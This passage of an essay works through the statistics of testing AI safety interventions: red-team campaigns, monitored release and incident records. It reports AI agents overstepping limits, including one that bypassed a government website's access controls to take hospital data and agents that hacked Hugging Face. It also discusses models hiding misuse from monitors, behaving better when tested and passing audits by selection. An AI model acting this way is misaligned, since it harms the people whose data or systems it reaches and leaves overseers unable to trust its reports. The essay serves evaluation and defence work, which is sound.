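| Comparison | Did the training lower the rate? | 4,670 new tasks on each copy | The difference is not significant | The training lowers the rate in this model on tasks like these |
| Attack | Does the benefit survive people trying to defeat it? | Ten red-team campaigns against each copy | The teams succeed about as often against both | The training makes the model harder to misuse for attackers of this skill |
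| Monitored release | Does it help in real use? | Random assignment of real sessions to the two copies | Misuse doesn't fall, or a serious incident occurs | The training reduces detectable misuse in the current service |

Developers already work in roughly this order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes containing models during research, then using them internally under close monitoring, then releasing them. The plan gives each step a size and a result that would stop the test.

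The temptation test can be small because misuse is common in it. If the untreated copy misuses the key in 20% of these tasks and the treated copy in 10%, a test with 200 tasks per copy will detect the difference about 80% of the time. Comparing several strengths of training also takes the fewest tasks at this stage. But a model that resists an obvious temptation may still misuse keys in ordinary work, so the later stages use ordinary tasks.

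### What a clean run shows

Developers often report that a model did nothing harmful in a set of tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much evidence such a result provides. Kaur works at the laboratory of APIsec, a security company, and describes the mathematics as elementary.

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, contains 520 harmful requests. A model that misbehaves on 0.6% of requests has less than a 5% chance of getting through all 520 without misbehaving, so a test with no misbehavior puts the rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

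A clean run should also change how likely we think it is that the rate is 0.5% and not 1%. By Kaur's formula, the odds change by a factor of:

[(1 − 0.005) ÷ (1 − 0.01)]ⁿ

For 458 tasks, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favor of the lower rate. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a 91% chance. Someone who began by giving it a 2% chance, the success rate of Alzheimer's drugs in Kim and colleagues' count, would now give it only 17%.

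But a clean run is a bad condition for continuing. Even if the training works exactly as hoped, the treated copy has only about a 10% chance of completing 458 tasks without a failure. A developer who insisted on a clean run would throw away nine out of ten interventions as good as this one. A few failures are still compatible with success, as these calculations for 458 tasks show:

| Failures | Chance if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 0.5% | Change in the odds that the rate is 0.5% |
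|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10 times higher |
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 5 times higher |
| 2 | 11% | 27% | 2.5 times higher |
| 3 | 16% | 20% | 1.2 times higher |
| 4 or more | 67% | 20% | About 3.4 times lower |

The screening run therefore uses more tasks, 1,950 in total, and a copy passes if it has no more than 12 failures. A copy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% about 81% of the time. A pass still doesn't show that the training lowered the rate, because these tasks may be easier than the ones the developer used to measure the original 1%.

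### Comparing the two copies

To find out whether the training made the difference, the developer has to run both copies on the same kind of task. The usual formula for the number of tests is:

tests per copy = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 7.85 reflects the conventional standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding the expected difference if it exists (the test's power). Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 4,670 tests per copy. Kaur estimates that using only the 520 requests in AdvBench would give a power of about 23%.

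The number grows quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. The times below are for a developer who runs 100 ten-minute tasks at once.

| Failure rate, before and after | Clean run that shifts the odds tenfold | Comparison, tests per copy | Time to test both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 43 | 430 | 1.4 hours |
| 1% and 0.5% | 458 | 4,670 | 16 hours |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 4,602 | 47,000 | 6.5 days |
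| 0.01% and 0.005% | 46,049 | 470,000 | 65 days |

More computers would shorten the 65 days, but developers can afford only so many tests. Kaur calculates that with a limit of 100,000 tests, even a run with no harms cannot double the odds that the true rate is the lower one if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

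If the training passes, the developer can claim that it lowers the failure rate, but not that it halves it. If the training works as expected, the untreated copy will fail about 47 times and the treated copy about 23 times, which is compatible with any reduction from about 19% to 70%. And if the untreated copy fails 47 times, the treated copy can fail up to 29 times, a reduction of only 38%, and the difference will still be statistically significant.

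All these figures assume that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Benchmark developers commonly write many variations on a few templates, and a model that fails one variation is more likely to fail the others. The standard correction is:

effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In this formula, m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.1, 4,670 tests give about as much information as 2,460 independent ones, so the developer would need almost 8,900 to match 4,670 independent tests. With 25 variations and the same correlation, it would need almost 15,900. Giving both copies the same tasks recovers some of the lost precision, because an unusually hard template then lowers both copies' results.

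Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but counted prompts rather than answers, so readers can't work out what share of answers was harmful, which is what matters to users.

The tasks also have to resemble real work. Kaur found that the wording of requests in two public benchmarks was about three times as similar to one another as to real users' requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Working conditions matter too. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The invented agent's 1% is therefore an average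 over one particular mixture of tasks, and a customer with harder tasks might see 5%.

Finally, testing one treated copy on 4,670 tasks gives evidence only about that copy. Training is partly random, so a claim about the method needs several copies. Suppose the developer trains four copies with the method and four without, and every treated copy has a lower rate than every untreated one. If the method had no effect, that ordering would occur by chance once in 70 times.

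### What counts as one attack

A red team might send a model hundreds of messages, changing each one in response to the last answer. Kaur counts this whole campaign as one test, because the messages depend on each other. A second test needs a different team, starting from scratch.

Even a few campaigns can be very informative if the team is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If another team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns in a row by teams like this would raise the odds less than eightfold. Both teams have the same success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

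To measure how reliably its red teams find the flaw, the developer needs a positive control, a model that it knows has the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. In the invented plan, the untreated copy is the control, and the teams don't know which copy they are attacking. If they get the untreated copy to misuse a key in nine of ten campaigns and the treated copy to do so in three of ten, a difference that large would be unlikely by chance alone (P = 0.02).

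### The chance of passing every stage

A series of tests can reject a good intervention even when each test seems reasonable. If the training really does halve the rate, it has about an 80% chance of passing each of the first three stages. Its chance of passing all three is:

0.80 × 0.81 × 0.80 ≈ 0.52

So the developer would abandon about half of all interventions that work this well. It could keep about 86% of them by using larger tests, with 325 tasks per copy in the temptation test, 3,150 in the screening run (allowing 22 failures) and 7,700 per copy in the comparison. The comparison would then take 26 hours instead of 16, which seems well worth it. In a drug trial, the same change would mean recruiting hundreds or thousands more patients.

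Useless training would pass all three stages only about 3 times in 100,000 if the developer tries only once. But developers revise and try again. If ten useless versions each go through the screening run, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes it.

Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this kind of loop for whole models. The developer audits a model, looks for the cause of any sign of misalignment, rewinds the training, and tries again until the signs disappear. The essay warns that each round selects for models that can get past the audits. It suggests that developers with many good and varied audits might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of rounds could be too many for developers with only two or three audits. In the invented plan, the developer should count its revisions and use new tasks for each one.

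### Monitoring after release

OpenAI, which checks users' reactions for signs of failure, notes that some failures appear only in the full range of real use. So the last stage of the plan is a trial on real sessions, starting with a small share of customers.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows for certain which sessions contain misuse, so the developer relies on a monitor, usually another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its business customers, cautions that a flag only means a session needs review, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

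Suppose misuse occurs in 0.01% of real sessions without the training and 0.005% with it. A perfect monitor would need about 470,000 sessions with each copy of the model to detect the difference, which a large service could supply in days. If the monitor also raises false alarms in 0.02% of sessions, the share it flags falls only from 0.03% to 0.025%, and the trial needs about 1.7 million sessions per copy. Reviewers can reduce the number of sessions needed by checking the flagged ones without knowing which copy was running.

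Missed cases are a bigger problem. If the monitor misses the same share for both copies, the comparison is still fair, though it takes longer. But if the training taught the agent to hide its misuse, the monitor would flag fewer cases even if misuse hadn't fallen. Reading random unflagged sessions is a weak check for this. Finding no misuse in 3,000 of them shows only that the rate of missed misuse is likely below 0.1%, which is ten times the rate the developer is trying to halve. A more efficient check is to plant known cases of misuse, including well-hidden ones, and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of ordinary traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring.

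OpenAI also publishes reports of its agents' misbehaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the rules for these in September 2026 and came with the first six. By 16 October there were 19. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

The record is good evidence that certain behaviours occur, and it can suggest causes. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Its written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. The task's automated grader did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, so training may have rewarded it. The developer of the invented agent could turn this case into a test task and check whether its own graders reward misuse of keys. Such detail is unusual.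 *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that voluntary incident databases usually leave out an agent's reasoning.

Nobody can use OpenAI's incident record to calculate how often its agents misbehave, or whether a safety intervention has reduced the misbehaviour, because the record doesn't include the total number of sessions. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report that covers 27 occurrences and another that gives the number only as "many". OpenAI reports incidents voluntarily, and outsiders have sometimes published them before the company did.

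Late discovery also makes recent months look safer than they were. All four incidents that OpenAI added in October happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. If it had introduced a safety intervention in July and counted known incidents at the end of that month, it would have missed at least three from before the change. Better monitoring has the opposite effect, making later months look worse by comparison. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may find more incidents even if its agents behave better. It also cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, which makes it hard to attribute any later fall in incidents to a particular intervention.

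Comparing companies by their incident counts would be just as misleading. In the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference mostly reflects how much each company had published.

An earlier OpenAI disclosure, from March 2026, did include a rough total. IT Brief UK reported that the company had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them caused by red-teaming, and none reached the highest level of severity. If there were at least 10 million sessions and the monitor would have caught every case at the highest level, finding none puts an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on the rate. Yet in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The earlier figure may have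 been accurate for the models and coding work it covered, but the hack came from models being tested internally without the usual safeguards.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies choices that anyone setting up an incident record has to make, such as who reports, which incidents count and whether reporting is compulsory. To help judge interventions, the record would also need the number of sessions monitored, an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses, and the dates when each incident happened and was discovered.

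### How models differ from patients

Most of the invented plan would be impossible with patients. An AI developer can make identical copies of a model, rerun the same situation with one detail changed, and restore an earlier state if an intervention goes wrong, none of which a drug company can do with a person. The developer can also examine the model's internal activity. The stages before the red-team campaigns would take a few days once the developer had written the tasks.

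Other differences make testing harder. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. People who want to misuse a model look for ways around its safeguards, a problem that Alzheimer's drugs don't face. Each new model is in effect a new patient, though the developer can repeat the comparison on it with another 16 hours of computing.

These differences can support opposite conclusions about the Alzheimer's record. One is that the record is too pessimistic a guide to AI safety interventions. Drug companies got doses wrong, enrolled the wrong people and treated them too late partly because each attempt took years, and an AI developer can correct such mistakes in weeks. Some safety interventions also have far larger effects than any Alzheimer's drug. Training cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, and a developer would need only about 60 tests per copy of the model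 to detect a difference that large, though part of the effect may come from the model recognising tests.

Being able to repeat tests quickly helps only if developers use some of the repeats to confirm their successes. Suppose a developer tries 100 interventions and two of them work. With the usual standards, about 1.6 of the working ones will pass a comparison, along with about 2.5 of the 98 useless ones, so most of those that pass will be useless. If the developer tests every success again on new tasks, it can expect to keep about 1.3 working interventions and 0.06 useless ones. This second test would take the AI developer less than a day per intervention, whereas a drug company would need years.

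The opposite conclusion is that the record is too encouraging. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* counts medicine among the fields where tests give good evidence about real use, and argues that AI may be different. A model might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. It might also behave well only while people control it, and nobody can safely test what it would do once they don't. The essay adds that AI systems were still too weak to show the deception researchers wanted to study, so testing them was like testing drugs on mice instead of human patients. That objection is much weaker now that researchers study deception directly in leading models, but the essay's concern about future systems far more capable than people remains.

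The high failure rate of Alzheimer's drugs is partly a sign that the trials can detect failure. Researchers could tell that semagacestat and verubecestat had failed because they could see patients decline and compare them with a placebo group. If a safety intervention fails against a harm that is rare or that the model conceals, the developer may see the same clean results as if it had worked. A field with this problem could have a much lower recorded failure rate than Alzheimer's research and still be doing worse.

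The right conclusion depends on the harm. Testing is much easier than in medicine when an agent misuses keys in 1% of tasks and leaves traces in its logs, so a developer has little excuse for not testing properly. But if an agent would sabotage its developer once in ten million sessions and cover its tracks, even clean results on every test in the plan would be weak evidence.
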